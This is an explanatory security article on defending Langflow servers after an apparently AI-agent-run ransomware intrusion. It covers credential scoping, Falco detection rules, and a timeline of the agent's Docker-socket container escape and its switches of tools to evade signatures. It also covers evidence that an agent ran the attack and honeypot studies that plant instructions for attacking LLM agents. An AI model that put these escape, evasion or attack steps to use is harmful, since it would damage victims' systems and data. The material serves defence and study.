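The company and numbers in this example are invented to show how the controls combine. The company's Langflow server holds five credentials, which together give access to twelve systems.

| Credential | What the flows need | What it reaches at the start |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider key | One model | The company's AI account, without a spending limit (1) |
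| AWS key | A folder of documents | The documents, the invoices, and the payroll system through a password in the company's secrets manager (3) |
| Postgres password | Langflow's own database | Langflow's database and the staff database (2) |
| MinIO password | Uploaded files | Uploads, backups and Terraform state (3) |
| MySQL root password | The product list | The product, order and customer databases (3) |

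Suppose an attacker takes over the server, copies everything it can read, and can still connect to all these systems from elsewhere after the company disconnects the server. The company has added the controls below one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place.

| Control added | Systems in reach during the break-in | Systems in reach an hour after disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
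| All five credentials moved to a secrets manager that Langflow may read | 12 | 12 |
| One narrow account per service, with no root login | 5 | 5 |
| Daily spending cap on the AI key | 5, with a limited AI bill | 5, with a limited AI bill |
| One-hour credentials for AWS, Postgres and MySQL | 5 | 2 |
| Nightly copy of the product list placed with the documents, and the MySQL login removed | 4 | 2 |

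Narrow accounts make the largest difference and require no new product. Moving the credentials changes nothing by itself, but it makes the one-hour credentials easier to introduce. The measure in the last row takes the least work to maintain because there is no password to protect or replace. The attacker can still erase Langflow's own database and the uploads, so the company needs backups of both somewhere the server can't reach.

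### The root password of unknown origin

These measures might not have protected the database in the first intrusion, because the agent already had the MySQL root password. Sysdig doesn't know where the password came from. ITPro writes that a person found the initial credentials for the break-in, but doesn't say where. The Langflow flaw required no credentials, so ITPro probably means the database password, which would fit CyberScoop's inference of an earlier compromise.

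Passwords can leak in many ways without anyone touching the server they protect. The key-hunting tool in Clark's May report searches code-sharing sites such as CodePen and JSFiddle, where people paste working keys and forget to delete them. It also looks for database addresses, which often include the password. Nothing connects the tool to JadePuffer, but it shows that criminals collect such passwords systematically.

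The agent entered Langflow through a software flaw, and nobody outside the operation knows how the root password leaked, so Barney goes too far in tracing every entry point in the case to poor management of credentials. Roey Eliyahu of Salt Security, quoted by ITPro, suggests that companies find out which AI systems hold credentials and what those credentials can reach. This is the right place to start for the Langflow server. For the database, the owner has to start with the database itself and ask which accounts can open it, from where, and who may have had their passwords over the years.

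If root can log in to MySQL over the network, an attacker with an old copy of the root password could still reach all three of the illustrative company's MySQL databases after the last control in the table is applied. That raises the number of systems within reach from four to seven, even though the Langflow server is as well protected as before. The fix has to be made on the database server. Besides limiting where root can log in from, the owner should give root a password that no other server shares, and change it whenever somebody who knew it leaves. MySQL can also require a client certificate, a file that the connecting computer must hold, so that a leaked password isn't enough to log in.

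### Replacing credentials after a break-in

After a compromise, the owner first needs a list of everything the attacker could have read. Clark's advice covers environment variables, credential files and the cloud metadata service on any machine that has run a vulnerable Langflow version. The list should also include Langflow's database and whatever the stolen credentials opened. In the first intrusion, that meant the keys in MinIO's credentials file and any passwords in the Terraform state. Ben Ronallo of the security firm Black Duck advises tracing what the compromised machine could reach as well as what happened on it.

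The owner then disconnects the server and revokes the old credentials before issuing new ones to a clean replacement. The order matters because an attacker who still has access can read the new credentials as they arrive. The developers of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, replaced their credentials on March 1, 2026, after a break-in. Aqua Security's *Trivy supply chain attack* acknowledges that they missed some, and on March 19 the attacker used remaining access to publish a malicious version of the scanner. The replacement took a few days, and Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* notes that a still-valid token could have let the attacker steal the new secrets during that time. The compromised Trivy also leaked a LiteLLM publishing token, which led to the malicious LiteLLM releases.

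Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* recommends revoking all credentials at once before issuing replacements, even though applications will stop working in the meantime. Routine practice is the reverse. MLflow's *Key rotation*, written for another AI tool, suggests setting up the new key alongside the old one and deleting the old one after checking that everything works. That is sensible for a scheduled change, but after a theft it gives the thief extra time. A company that can't revoke everything together should start with credentials that can create or read others, such as cloud administrator keys and access to the secrets manager. Database administrator credentials come next, then storage credentials, and finally AI keys with a spending cap.

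Several mistakes leave an old credential working:

- Deleting a key from Langflow removes only Langflow's copy. As Langflow's *API keys and authentication* explains, the owner has to cancel the key with the provider that issued it.
- Changing an environment variable doesn't always update the copy in Langflow's database. Langflow keeps values that a user has saved by hand, and some older values from before an upgrade.
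- Replacing Langflow's secret key protects the current database, but an attacker who copied the old database and the old key can still decrypt that copy. The owner needs to replace both the secret key and every credential it protected.
- A tool may have more than one encryption key. In n8n, a program similar to Langflow, the built-in rotation changes the key that encrypts the data but leaves the main instance key as it was, according to n8n's *Rotate encryption keys*.
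- New passwords don't remove accounts that the attacker created, such as the extra Nacos administrator in the first intrusion.

Nobody can revoke a cryptocurrency wallet, so the owner has to move the money to a new one before the thief takes it. After revoking any other credential, the owner can try it from another machine to confirm that the service refuses it.

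## Detecting hostile behaviour on a compromised server

Narrow credentials limit what an intruder can reach, but defenders still have to notice the intruder. An attacker who can run code on a server soon has to start programs, open files or connect to other machines. Runtime detection looks for any such actions that the server's own software doesn't need to perform.

### How a sensor turns system calls into alerts

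A program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, contact another machine or start another program. Each request is a system call, and Linux has more than 300 kinds. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Data Sources*, every program uses system calls constantly for everything except pure computation, so a record of them gives a detailed picture of what each program does. This is true whether a person, a script or an AI agent wrote the program.

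Falco is a free, open-source tool that works this way. According to InfoQ's *Falco, Cloud-Native Security Tool for Kubernetes, Graduates from CNCF* (2024), Sysdig created it in 2016. In 2018 it joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source cloud software. Falco records system calls through an add-on to the kernel or through eBPF, a way of running small programs safely inside the kernel. In the Sysdig article *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) explain that such a sensor works independently of the applications it monitors. It also records each process's ancestry, which is the chain of programs that led to it. An attacker who has taken over Langflow can't switch the sensor off from there, but one with root on the host can, so the alerts should go to another machine straight away.

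A Falco rule has a condition, a message and a priority. In Falco's simplest example, the rule issues a warning whenever bash starts inside a container. Bash is a common shell, a program that runs typed commands. One of Falco's *Default Rules* is more useful on a real server. It raises an alert when a program on a list of server programs starts a shell, unless either the program or the shell is a known exception. The exceptions include GitLab, log-rotation programs and a PostgreSQL backup tool, all of which start shells in normal use. The alert shows the user, the command and up to seven generations of parent processes.

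Falco's standard settings would not cover most of what JadePuffer did. Falco's July 2025 overview lists 90 rules, of which only 25 come with the program. The owner has to install the other 65 separately, including the rules on scheduled tasks, privileged containers, entry into the host's namespaces, and databases that start other programs. The shell rule is one of the 25, but it applies only to the server programs on its list. Langflow runs as a Python process, so its owner should check whether the list includes it and add it if not.

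### Behaviours to watch

Apart from the mass encryption of files, Clark's two reports recommend alerts on six kinds of behaviour.

A web application that starts other programs is often the earliest sign of a break-in. In the second intrusion, the agent first ran three commands that show the current user and the machine's type and name. Most web applications do their work inside their own process and never run such commands. Clark writes that a tool that monitors new processes under the application's user account will catch the break-in whatever payload the attacker sends, but this is true only if the payload starts a program. Python code sent through the flaw can also read files and make connections from inside Langflow's own process, without starting a new one.

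Some ready-made rules also work only when the attacker is using a terminal. Elastic, which sells a competing sensor, has published rules for a similar attack on containers by a group called TeamPCP, and many of them apply only to interactive sessions. An agent that sends commands through a web flaw normally has no terminal, so those rules would probably have missed JadePuffer. Owners should check whether a rule is limited to interactive sessions before relying on it.

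The scheduled task in the first intrusion used cron, the standard Linux scheduler. Containers rarely need cron, because they are short-lived and, as Elastic points out, changes made inside them rarely survive a redeployment. Falco's rule covers the system-wide cron files and the command that edits a user's tasks. Elastic's rule also covers the folder that holds users' own tasks, so it would catch an attacker who wrote there directly. On an ordinary server, both rules will also flag a lot of routine administration. In the first report, Clark more narrowly recommends watching for scheduled tasks that make outbound connections. JadePuffer's task was easy to spot this way because it contacted a bare numerical address on an unusual port and ignored the reply.

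The usual rule for databases raises an alert when the database process starts another program. Falco and the monitoring company Datadog both have such a rule, and Datadog's, *Database process spawned shell*, covers shells and web download tools. Neither would have fired on what Clark describes, because the agent used MySQL's built-in functions to read and write files, so MySQL itself opened them. A useful rule would raise an alert when MySQL accesses files outside its own folders, such as the Docker socket or the kernel's information about other processes, both of which the agent tried to read. Some of these attempts may have failed, so the rule should count failures too. It would still have missed the agent's test file, which the agent wrote to the folder MySQL uses for exports.

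Runtime detection is weakest at the most destructive stage of the first intrusion. The agent encrypted the Nacos settings and deleted the databases with ordinary SQL, which every program uses to send commands to MySQL. The resulting system calls look much like those from an administrator's work. Clark recommends runtime detection for database processes, but the owner also needs the database's audit records and an alert on commands that delete whole databases.

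Use of the Docker socket is a much clearer sign of hostile behaviour. Langflow has no reason to create containers, so any use of the socket by its process should raise an alert. Falco has a rule for client programs such as `docker` starting inside a container, but the agent's scripts sent requests to the socket with curl, a common download tool, and later directly from Python. A rule therefore has to detect any connection to the socket, whichever program makes it. For applications that do need Docker, Clark suggests a proxy that passes on only the necessary requests. A proxy can also log every request, including those it refuses.

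A privileged container has nearly the same power over the host as root. The agent's containers also shared the host's process list and had the host's whole disk attached. Clark treats either setting on a privileged container as a high-confidence sign of an escape. He also lists host networking, but the script he prints doesn't enable it, so a rule that required all four settings would miss that script.

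Exceptions to this rule need care. An exception for the company's own images would have kept the rule from firing, because the script built its containers from an image, or packaged application, whose name looks like that of the company's own software. The script also deleted each container within seconds of using it, so listing the server's containers an hour later would have shown nothing unusual.

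The last behaviour is entry into the host's namespaces. Namespaces are the kernel feature that gives each container its own view of files, processes and the network. The script used nsenter, a standard Linux program, to join the namespaces of the host's first process, so that its commands would run as if started on the host. Clark says an application container has no legitimate reason to do this. Software that manages containers does it constantly, so Falco's rule has a long list of exceptions, but the rule exempts nsenter only when it runs on the host.

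Without a sensor, some of these actions still leave records, though several of the logs need setting up in advance.

| Behaviour | Legitimate software that does it | Where to look without a sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Web application starts another program | Health checks, file converters, Langflow components that run commands | Linux audit log, if configured to record new processes; web request logs show calls to Langflow's code-checking function |
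| Scheduled task calls an outside address | Backups, update checks, certificate renewal | Cron's entries in the system log; firewall logs with a connection every 30 minutes |
| Database process reads or writes system files | Imports, exports and backups, usually in one folder | MySQL's general query log, which is off by default |
| Application uses the Docker socket | Build servers, container dashboards, monitoring tools | Linux audit log, if configured to record socket connections; a proxy's log |
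| Someone creates a privileged container | Storage drivers, network plugins, security sensors | Docker's short event history, which gives the image but not the privileged setting |
| Container process enters the host's namespaces | Container software, network plugins, administrators fixing a fault | Linux audit log, if configured to record this system call |

Companies that use Kubernetes can also check its audit log, which records requests for new containers and their settings. In Elastic's simulated attack, this log revealed the privileged containers. It would not have recorded JadePuffer's, because the agent sent its commands directly to Docker.

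### The second intrusion, minute by minute

Clark gives the times of seven script versions, from 12:07:01 to 12:12:28, which is 5 minutes 27 seconds, but reports the interval as 5 minutes 24 seconds. Clark also mentions six scripts, but lists seven versions and five file names. These slips don't affect the choice of alerts. A bigger limitation is that Clark prints only the last script in full and describes each of the others in one line, so for some alerts only the latest possible starting time is known.

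| Time | What the agent did | First chance for an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12:07:01 | Ran basic commands, probed internal services, tested the Docker socket, tried to download the ransomware | New process under Langflow; download tool in a container; use of the Docker socket |
| 12:07:01 | Wrote a script that sent requests to the socket with curl | Possibly a privileged container |
| 12:07:25 | Added a way to copy files out through the kernel's process information | No new kind |
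| 12:08:08 | Moved repeated code into one function, with a fixed process number | Possibly entry into the host's namespaces |
| 12:08:39 | Switched to a new container for each command | Privileged container, at the latest |
| 12:09:01 | Replaced curl with direct requests from Python | No new kind; a rule that matched curl would stop working |
| 12:10:04 | Looked up the process number automatically; added the copy and a trial run | No new kind |
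| 12:12:28 | Added live encryption and a count of encrypted files | Entry into the host's namespaces, at the latest; encrypted files, if the ransomware ran |

An alert on the Docker socket could have fired before the first script existed, at least 5 minutes 27 seconds before the live encryption step. An alert on privileged containers would have given at least 3 minutes 49 seconds' warning. A company that watched only for encrypted files would have had no warning. How useful a few minutes' warning is depends on how well the company has prepared its response.

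The earliest alerts are the most ambiguous. Someone debugging Langflow might well run the same three basic commands, so an alert on them alone hardly justifies shutting a server down. The same commands followed by a connection to the Docker socket are much harder to explain. Falco's notes on privileged containers suggest combining alerts in this way. The start of such a container is mainly worth recording, but it becomes more suspicious if another rule fires inside it.

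### The missing ransomware file

Because the download failed, it is doubtful that the ransomware was there to run, so the table's last row is uncertain. The final script never checks whether one step worked before starting the next. If the file was missing, the script would have failed to copy it, tried to start a program that didn't exist, and still gone on to count encrypted files.

Some evidence points the other way. The version from 12:10:04 already included a trial run, in which ENCFORGE lists the files it would encrypt without changing them, and the next version went on to live encryption. The agent had corrected one failure after another, so it would more likely have dealt with a missing file than added a step that needed it. The 2 minutes 24 seconds between these two versions is also the longest gap in the sequence and leaves time for a second download that Clark didn't report.

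The script prints the result of every step, so its output would show whether ENCFORGE ran. So would a runtime detection sensor's record of ENCFORGE starting. Clark publishes neither. Sysdig's researchers analysed a copy of ENCFORGE that they fetched from the attacker's server, so their analysis doesn't show whether it ran on the compromised server. According to The Hacker News' *New ENCFORGE ransomware targets AI* (2026), they disclosed a single session and no evidence of ENCFORGE anywhere else. Sysdig has therefore shown only an attempt at encryption. If the compromised server was a honeypot, even the Docker service behind the socket may have been simulated, which would make the escape doubtful too.

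ENCFORGE deletes itself after running, so its absence from the disk doesn't show that it never ran. Files ending in `.locked`, ransom notes and process records are better evidence of whether it did.

### How quickly indicators and signatures go stale

An indicator of compromise is a specific trace of one attack, such as an internet address or a file's hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes completely if a single byte changes. A behavioural rule matches an action, regardless of who carries it out or which file they use.

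| What the defender matches | Example from JadePuffer | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a script | First container-escape script | 24 seconds later, with the next version |
| Hash of a finished program | ENCFORGE | When the operator rebuilds or repacks it |
| Text inside a program | Names of ENCFORGE's source folders | When the developer renames them |
| Address | Source of both intrusions | When the operator changes servers |
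| Program name | curl | When the agent makes the request another way |
| Behaviour | Langflow's process connects to the Docker socket | When the attacker finds a route that doesn't need the socket |

The agent wrote a new version of its script every 54 seconds on average. No security company can discover, check and distribute signatures that fast, and the 600 or more payloads in the first intrusion would have been no easier to keep up with. The agent also decoded its later scripts inside Langflow, so a search for the usual decoding command finds nothing. The scripts still had to go through the Docker socket to reach the host.

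Published attacker addresses are worth blocking and searching for in old logs, but they can't be relied on to catch the next attacker. The source address in Clark's first report appeared again in the second intrusion, so a company that had blocked it on July 1 would have stopped that connection later in the month. However, the server that held the ransomware was new, and an operator can rent another in minutes. Falco has deprecated its rule for lists of attackers' addresses and switched it off by default, with a note that it is hard to run in practice.

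File signatures regain some of their value against ENCFORGE because the operator intends to reuse the program, which gives defenders something stable to look for. When Sysdig checked, common threat intelligence tools recognised neither the hash of the compressed file on the attacker's server nor the hash of the unpacked program.

Clark also published a rule for YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns. It looks for text that would survive a rebuild of ENCFORGE, or for the attacker's public encryption key, so it should last longer than a hash. But it requires a file larger than 2 MB, and the compressed version is only about 1.5 MB. A scanner that doesn't unpack files first will miss ENCFORGE in the form in which the attacker delivers it. (The rule as published also has one closing parenthesis too many, in the line that lists `$unique_key`, and users will have to remove it before YARA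 accepts the rule.)

Behavioural rules also become outdated if they depend on names. On the attacker's server, Sysdig found a copy of Python whose file name began with the Greek letter pi in place of "py". The agent didn't use it in the second intrusion, but it would get past any rule that looks for a process called `python3`. Rules last longer when they match something the attacker can't avoid. An agent can rename Python or do without curl, but it has to connect to the Docker socket to send commands through it.

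### How strong is the case for runtime detection?

Sysdig's commercial interest in runtime detection also includes Falco. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Falco Graduation* (2024) says Loris Degioanni created Falco and founded Sysdig, which sells maintained rules and a larger product built on Falco. In *Agentic AI Tooling*, Magallon (2026) calls runtime security the missing layer for AI agents and ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration. Falco is free, so a company can follow most of Clark's advice without paying Sysdig, although its staff will need time to adjust the rules.

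Other companies sell similar rules, but this is only modest support for the advice. Trend Micro's list includes "DB program spawned process" and "Launch Privileged Container", which are the names Falco uses. Trend Micro probably took them from Falco, in which case its list isn't an independent judgement about what works. Elastic and Datadog wrote their own rules, but they also profit when customers want runtime detection.

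There is little independent evidence of how well Elastic and Falco detect attacks. Elastic's simulated attack set off more than 130 alerts, which its AI feature combined into a single account of the attack. This shows that the rules can fire on an attack Elastic already knew about, but Elastic gives no figures for false alarms or for attacks its staff hadn't studied. Falco passed an outside security audit before CNCF gave it "graduated" status, but that kind of audit covers the security of Falco's own code, not how many attacks it detects. A proper test would involve running unfamiliar attacks against a busy server and publishing both the misses and the false alarms.

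The JadePuffer case doesn't fill this gap. Sysdig was watching the Langflow server, but Clark doesn't report that any of the recommended alerts fired, or when. He lists them as opportunities for detection, and the times in the table above are inferred from the agent's actions.

Sysdig's Magallon acknowledges that "traditional behavioral baselines do not work for AI agents", because an agent may take different steps each time it does the same task. Agents also start shells, read files and call outside services as part of their normal work. Hernández and Lo Prete recorded a coding agent that started 64 programs in ten seconds while its user saw a single response. An alert on every new process would therefore be almost useless on a server where a company runs its own agents. Both articles favour rules against actions that are suspicious whatever the program's task, such as reading private login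 keys.

By that standard, the Docker socket and privileged-container alerts are the best to start with on a Langflow server. They should produce few false alarms there, and the reasons for using them depend more on how Docker works than on Sysdig's claims. The alert on new processes comes next, once the owner knows which programs the company's own flows start.

A company can do some of the missing testing itself. On a copy of the server, an employee can run a harmless command from Langflow's account, connect to the Docker socket, start and delete a privileged container, and schedule a task that contacts one of the company's own addresses. The employee can then record which alerts arrived, how long they took and who received them. The test is worth repeating at night. The company can also count the alerts from an ordinary week, since staff who dismiss fifty false alerts a day will probably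 dismiss a real one.

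## Telling an AI agent from a human or a script

A behavioural alert fires whether a person, a script or an AI agent is behind the attack, so a defender can stop an intrusion without knowing which one it faces. Knowing this still helps with planning, because an agent that repairs its own mistakes in seconds leaves less time to respond and is likely to try another route when one fails. It also helps in judging Sysdig's claim to have found the first ransomware attack run by an agent.

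Clark gives four reasons to think that a language model ran the first intrusion. The attack code had comments explaining it, the attacker corrected errors quickly and specifically and responded to text planted on the target, and the ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that technical documentation uses as an example. The quick corrections are the strongest evidence.

### The 31-second login repair

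Nacos stores a hash of each password, not the password itself, so the agent had to produce a hash when it added its own administrator account to the database. Clark published the time of each step.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds since the last step | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | – | Added the account, using a second copy of Python to make the hash |
| 19:34:36 | 12 | Tried to log in and failed |
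| 19:34:48 | 12 | Tried Nacos's default login, and made a hash for a simpler password by the same method |
| 19:35:07 | 19 | Deleted the account and created it again, making the hash directly in the running program |
| 19:35:18 | 11 | Logged in |

The 31 seconds run from the failed login to the corrected account. Clark explains that the second copy of Python probably couldn't find the hashing library and returned nothing, so the account had a blank hash that no password could match. The 15-line corrected payload changed both the password and the method, so the successful login alone doesn't show which one the agent blamed. But the payload also printed the library's version number, which suggests that the agent suspected the library.

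A person typing could not have read the result, found the cause and written those 15 lines in the time available. A prewritten script could have included a second method in case the first failed, but it would normally have switched in a fraction of a second, and its author would have had to foresee this fault. The gaps of 11 to 19 seconds are about what a language model needs to read a result and write a short program. A person copying messages between the server and a chatbot might just manage one such exchange, but would struggle to keep it up for long. (Clark says the 600 or more payloads came in a "compressed window" but doesn't give its length, so nobody can work out the average pace.)

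The repair shows that the agent did the work for 54 seconds, in an example Clark chose because it was the clearest. A person could still have watched the agent and occasionally given it a new goal.

Other corrections fit the same pattern. When MinIO replied in a different format from the one the agent had requested, the agent's next payload was written to read that format. When a forged Nacos token failed because the owner had set a custom key, the agent dropped that approach. Clark calls such corrections accurate diagnoses, which may be too generous in one case. When the database wouldn't delete, the agent apparently worked out why, but its fix may have been wrong. It switched off MySQL's link check with a global setting, which MySQL applies only to connections opened afterwards. As printed, the fix wouldn't have helped the connection that ran it, and Clark doesn't show the result.

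### Comments, planted text and the Bitcoin address

The comments in the payloads explained each step, identified the largest database and ranked targets by expected return. Clark argues that people don't annotate one-line programs they will run once and throw away, whereas language models do so by default. The comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code but much weaker evidence that a model ran the attack, because a person who asks a chatbot for a script and runs it by hand gets the same comments.

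The planted text is harder to assess because Clark publishes neither the text nor the attacker's response to it. He says that the attacker read free text on the target and then did something that made sense only if it had understood the text, and that this happened again in sessions weeks apart. If he is right, the attacker was not a simple scanner, which only matches fixed patterns. But a person could also have read the text, so this evidence suggests an AI agent only when combined with the timing evidence.

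The Bitcoin address is the weakest of the four pieces of evidence. The wallet has received about 46 bitcoin in 737 transactions, and somebody moved each deposit out immediately. If the model copied the address from its training data, a stranger owns the wallet and would have collected any ransom. If the operator owns it, the address has no bearing on whether the attack was automated. Clark says it is unresolved which explanation is true, so it is odd to count the address as support.

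The ransom note in ENCFORGE, from the second intrusion, has no Bitcoin address as Clark prints it, and tells victims to email for payment instructions. The operator may have made that change after noticing a wrong address in the first note, but this is weak evidence because many operators would choose the same arrangement anyway. Both notes give the same email address, so the operator probably supplied the one in the first note.

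The table compares each piece of evidence with four explanations of who was running the commands.

| Evidence | Prewritten script | Person typing | Person using a chatbot by copy and paste | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that give reasons | Possible, if a model wrote the script | Unlikely | Expected | Expected |
| Specific repair in 31 seconds | Very unlikely | Practically impossible | Unlikely | Expected |
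| Sensible response to planted text | Very unlikely | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| Bitcoin address from documentation | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

An agent is the only explanation that fits all four rows well. The second row is the main evidence for it, and Clark has published more detail on that row than on the others.

### The person behind the agent

Clark told CyberScoop that a person still set up the operation, provided its servers and chose the victim. That person probably also supplied the database password, though Sysdig doesn't know where it came from. In the same interview, Clark described the attack as "driven end-to-end by the model's own decision-making". Both statements can be true only if "end-to-end" begins after someone has picked a target and given the agent what it needs.

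Aaron Walton of Expel objected that much of the coverage had overlooked the human operator. He told Scholes that Sysdig had given the name JadePuffer to the operator, but second-hand reports were using it for the AI agent. Walton worried that readers would blame the model for a crime that people had directed and could be held responsible for, and would come to fear attacks in which the AI chooses the victims.

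Walton also thought the operator looked like an amateur, because they had let the agent encrypt a system without making sure anyone kept the key, and had provided no Bitcoin address of their own. The second reason assumes that the operator didn't supply the address, which Clark leaves open. The first is stronger, because a criminal who can't restore the data has nothing to sell, and later victims who hear about it are less likely to pay.

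The lost key may have been the agent's mistake rather than the operator's plan. After the first intrusion, ZeroFox, a threat intelligence company, judged that the payloads agents write are unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that don't work. The first ransom note also fits that judgment, since it describes the encryption as AES-256, while the MySQL function the agent used defaults to the weaker AES-128. Even so, an experienced extortionist would have tested the method before using it on a real victim, so Walton's reading still holds.

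ENCFORGE avoids this mistake by encrypting its file encryption key with a public key built into the program, so whoever holds the matching private key can recover the files. The operator had either learned from the mistake or bought or generated a better tool. Now that attackers can get help from AI, the quality of a program is no longer a reliable sign of its user's skill.

None of this shows which model the operator used, and the AI provider keys that CyberScoop mentions were only loot.

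### How Bitdefender separated a person from an agent

A later case shows a finer way to use timing. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an attack that the security company Bitdefender investigated and wrote up in November 2026. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group (a criminal who carries out attacks with the group's software) broke into a group of UK schools. The attacker then linked the schools' separate account systems, so accounts from one could log in to another.

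On September 13 the attacker ran a command in PowerShell, the Windows tool for typed commands and scripts. The attacker ran the same command again 41 seconds later, a version with one part changed 49 seconds after that, and a complete rewrite for a different tool after a further 47 seconds. A person would normally need longer for the rewrite than for the small change. Across nine retries the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds, however much the command changed, while new tasks came minutes apart. Baciu thinks a person was choosing the tasks and a model was handling the retries.

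Some of the other signs resemble JadePuffer's. The 3AM attacker left confirmation files and numbered versions of the same script, and JadePuffer's agent wrote a file to mark the end of its cleanup before it began encrypting. The 3AM attacker also called the schools' backup software using a port and login method that didn't match the manufacturer's manual, the kind of mistake a model makes when it generates code without checking the documentation.

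Bitdefender couldn't examine the attacker's machine, so Baciu acknowledges that a person may have been copying text between the schools' network and a chatbot. That is quite plausible at 40 seconds or more per retry, so the evidence for an agent is weaker in the 3AM case than in the JadePuffer case.

We can also try Bitdefender's method on the second JadePuffer intrusion. The agent's script versions came 22 to 63 seconds apart, except for the last, which came after 144 seconds. That longer gap fell between the trial run and the version meant to encrypt files. A person may have reviewed the results and approved the next step, or the trial run may have taken that long. Clark reports nothing that would show which happened.

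### Self-explaining code as an alarm

Clark suggests that defenders use code comments describing a model's aims as a new way to detect and sort attacks. But legitimate coding agents write the same sort of comments. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that attacking agents may blend in with the legitimate agents that companies already run.

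Suppose a company's computers run 10,000 scripts a day. Coding agents wrote 2,000 of them, and 90% of those have explanatory comments. People and older tools wrote the other 8,000, and 5% of those have such comments. So 2,200 harmless scripts a day look like a model wrote them. On one day in the year, an attacker's agent runs 20 scripts, 19 of which have explanatory comments. The second row of the table is for a single server where nobody uses coding agents.

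| Where the alarm runs | Harmless alerts a day | Real alerts on the day of the attack | Share of that day's alerts that are real | Harmless alerts in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 2,200 | 19 | 0.9% | 803,000 |
| One quiet server | 2 | 19 | 90% | 730 |

The alarm catches 95% of the attacker's scripts in both rows. Across the whole company it is useless, because even on the only day with real alerts, staff would have to open more than a hundred to find one. It is far better on the quiet server, but only 19 of that server's 749 alerts over the year are real, or about 2.5%. The useful signal on that server is the jump from two alerts a day to 21.

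A Langflow server is closer to the first row of the table than the second, because its users write Python components for their flows, many of them presumably with a model's help. The database server had less activity, but the comments would not have appeared there, since they were in Python code on the Langflow server and only the database commands were sent on. The payloads also arrived encoded, so a defender would have had to record and decode each request before finding any comments.

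Attackers can easily get rid of the comments by telling the agent not to write any, or by having the program that sends the payloads delete them. The code will run the same without them. A person who wants an attack to look automated can just as easily add fake comments. An alarm that depended on comments would therefore mainly catch attackers who hadn't thought to remove them, which for now may be most attackers.

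The comments are more useful after another alert has fired. A responder already examining the payloads can use the comments to see which databases the agent considers valuable and may attack next. But the comments may be false. JadePuffer's agent wrote that it had already copied the data elsewhere, and Clark found no evidence that it had.

### Where to put a decoy

Decoys avoid most of the base-rate problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. A company can set up a fake server, leave a fake password in a settings file, or plant text that only a reader who understands language would act on. Nearly any use of the fake server or password is worth investigating.

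That argument was developed for human intruders. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested it on AI agents that were trying to export records from a mock company service. In the first test, the service had several decoys and a real weakness, a debugging page that showed a working key. The agent ignored every decoy, read the real key and exported the records in six requests. The test was run only once in each of two set-ups, but it shows that an agent with an easy way in has no need to explore.

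Ghifiardi then put the decoy where the weakness had been and ran 60 sessions with a second model.

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported the records | Sessions in which the defence identified and cut off the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Shows a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the real key alone prevented the theft. The decoy revealed the attacker, so the service could refuse all its other requests. In a separate test on Google's cloud, an attacker's login to a decoy server led the service to refuse the attacker's next request within about 0.3 seconds, even though the attacker held a valid key. All 100 requests from another client went through.

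These experiments were small, and the two models they used, with 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), are far smaller than the leading ones. In the 60 sessions, Ghifiardi told the agent which pages to look at, so the decoy's near-perfect score is weak evidence of how often an attacker would find one unaided.

JadePuffer's agent behaved differently from the one that ignored the decoys. It searched for every kind of credential at once and tried default passwords on whatever services it could reach. An attacker like that would probably run into decoys placed beside the real weakness. A fake cloud key among Langflow's environment variables would be a good first decoy, because the agent looked there almost immediately. The key should have no permissions and should raise an alert whenever anyone tries it. The owner still has to remove the real keys, since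 the agent collected everything it found.

Decoys can also catch the company's own software. In one of Ghifiardi's tests with several agents, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but read the debugging page, used the key it found there instead and lost its access. A person who has been given a key rarely looks for another. Where a company runs its own agents, use of a decoy is therefore a strong sign of an attack but not proof. A temporary block, such as the 15-minute one Ghifiardi's service used, is a better automatic response than a permanent one.

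### Planted text and requests for a name

Fake keys reveal an intruder but not whether it is an AI agent, a person or a script. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried to identify AI agents with decoy servers that displayed instructions for language models to run a made-up command and then answer a simple question. A script would not respond to these instructions. A person could answer the question but would need several seconds, whereas the agents in the researchers' own tests usually replied within 1.7 seconds.

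By January 2025, after about three months, the servers had recorded 8,130,731 attempts, of which eight, or roughly one in a million, came from possible AI agents. A test that wrongly flagged one attempt in ten thousand would have raised more than 800 false alarms alongside those eight possible agents. The proportion must be much higher now, given the growth in agent attacks that others reported during 2026, but nobody has published a comparable count.

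The speed test has become less reliable. Reworr and Volkov treated one of their eight cases as probably human because more than ten seconds often passed between commands. JadePuffer's agent took 11 to 19 seconds per step during the login repair because it was writing whole programs, so the same reasoning would misclassify it as human. How much working code an attacker produces in that time is a better guide than the time alone.

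Planted instructions have also become less effective. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) planted a well-known form of instruction on a decoy, asking attacking agents to report which model they were. In 30 runs with five models, no agent gave its real name. In the 21 runs that the researchers could assess, every agent recognised the text as an attempt to manipulate it, and in 12 of them the agent also called the server a trap. The agents kept attacking but warned their operators, who can then leave.

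JadePuffer's agent responded to planted text. Clark calls that text "context" and never describes it as an instruction, so it may have been something an intruder would expect to find, such as a note about another server. A model has less reason to suspect a trap in that kind of information than in an order.

Pasquini and colleagues had much more success when the service required the model's name as part of its ordinary procedure. One of their decoys was an MCP server that appeared to hold login keys for electrical substations. The client had to state which model it was using before the server would open a session, and then write several short documents, such as a log entry and a plan for undoing the change, before it would release the keys. In a direct comparison with the planted instructions, this method got agents to give their real model names in 14 of 15 runs.

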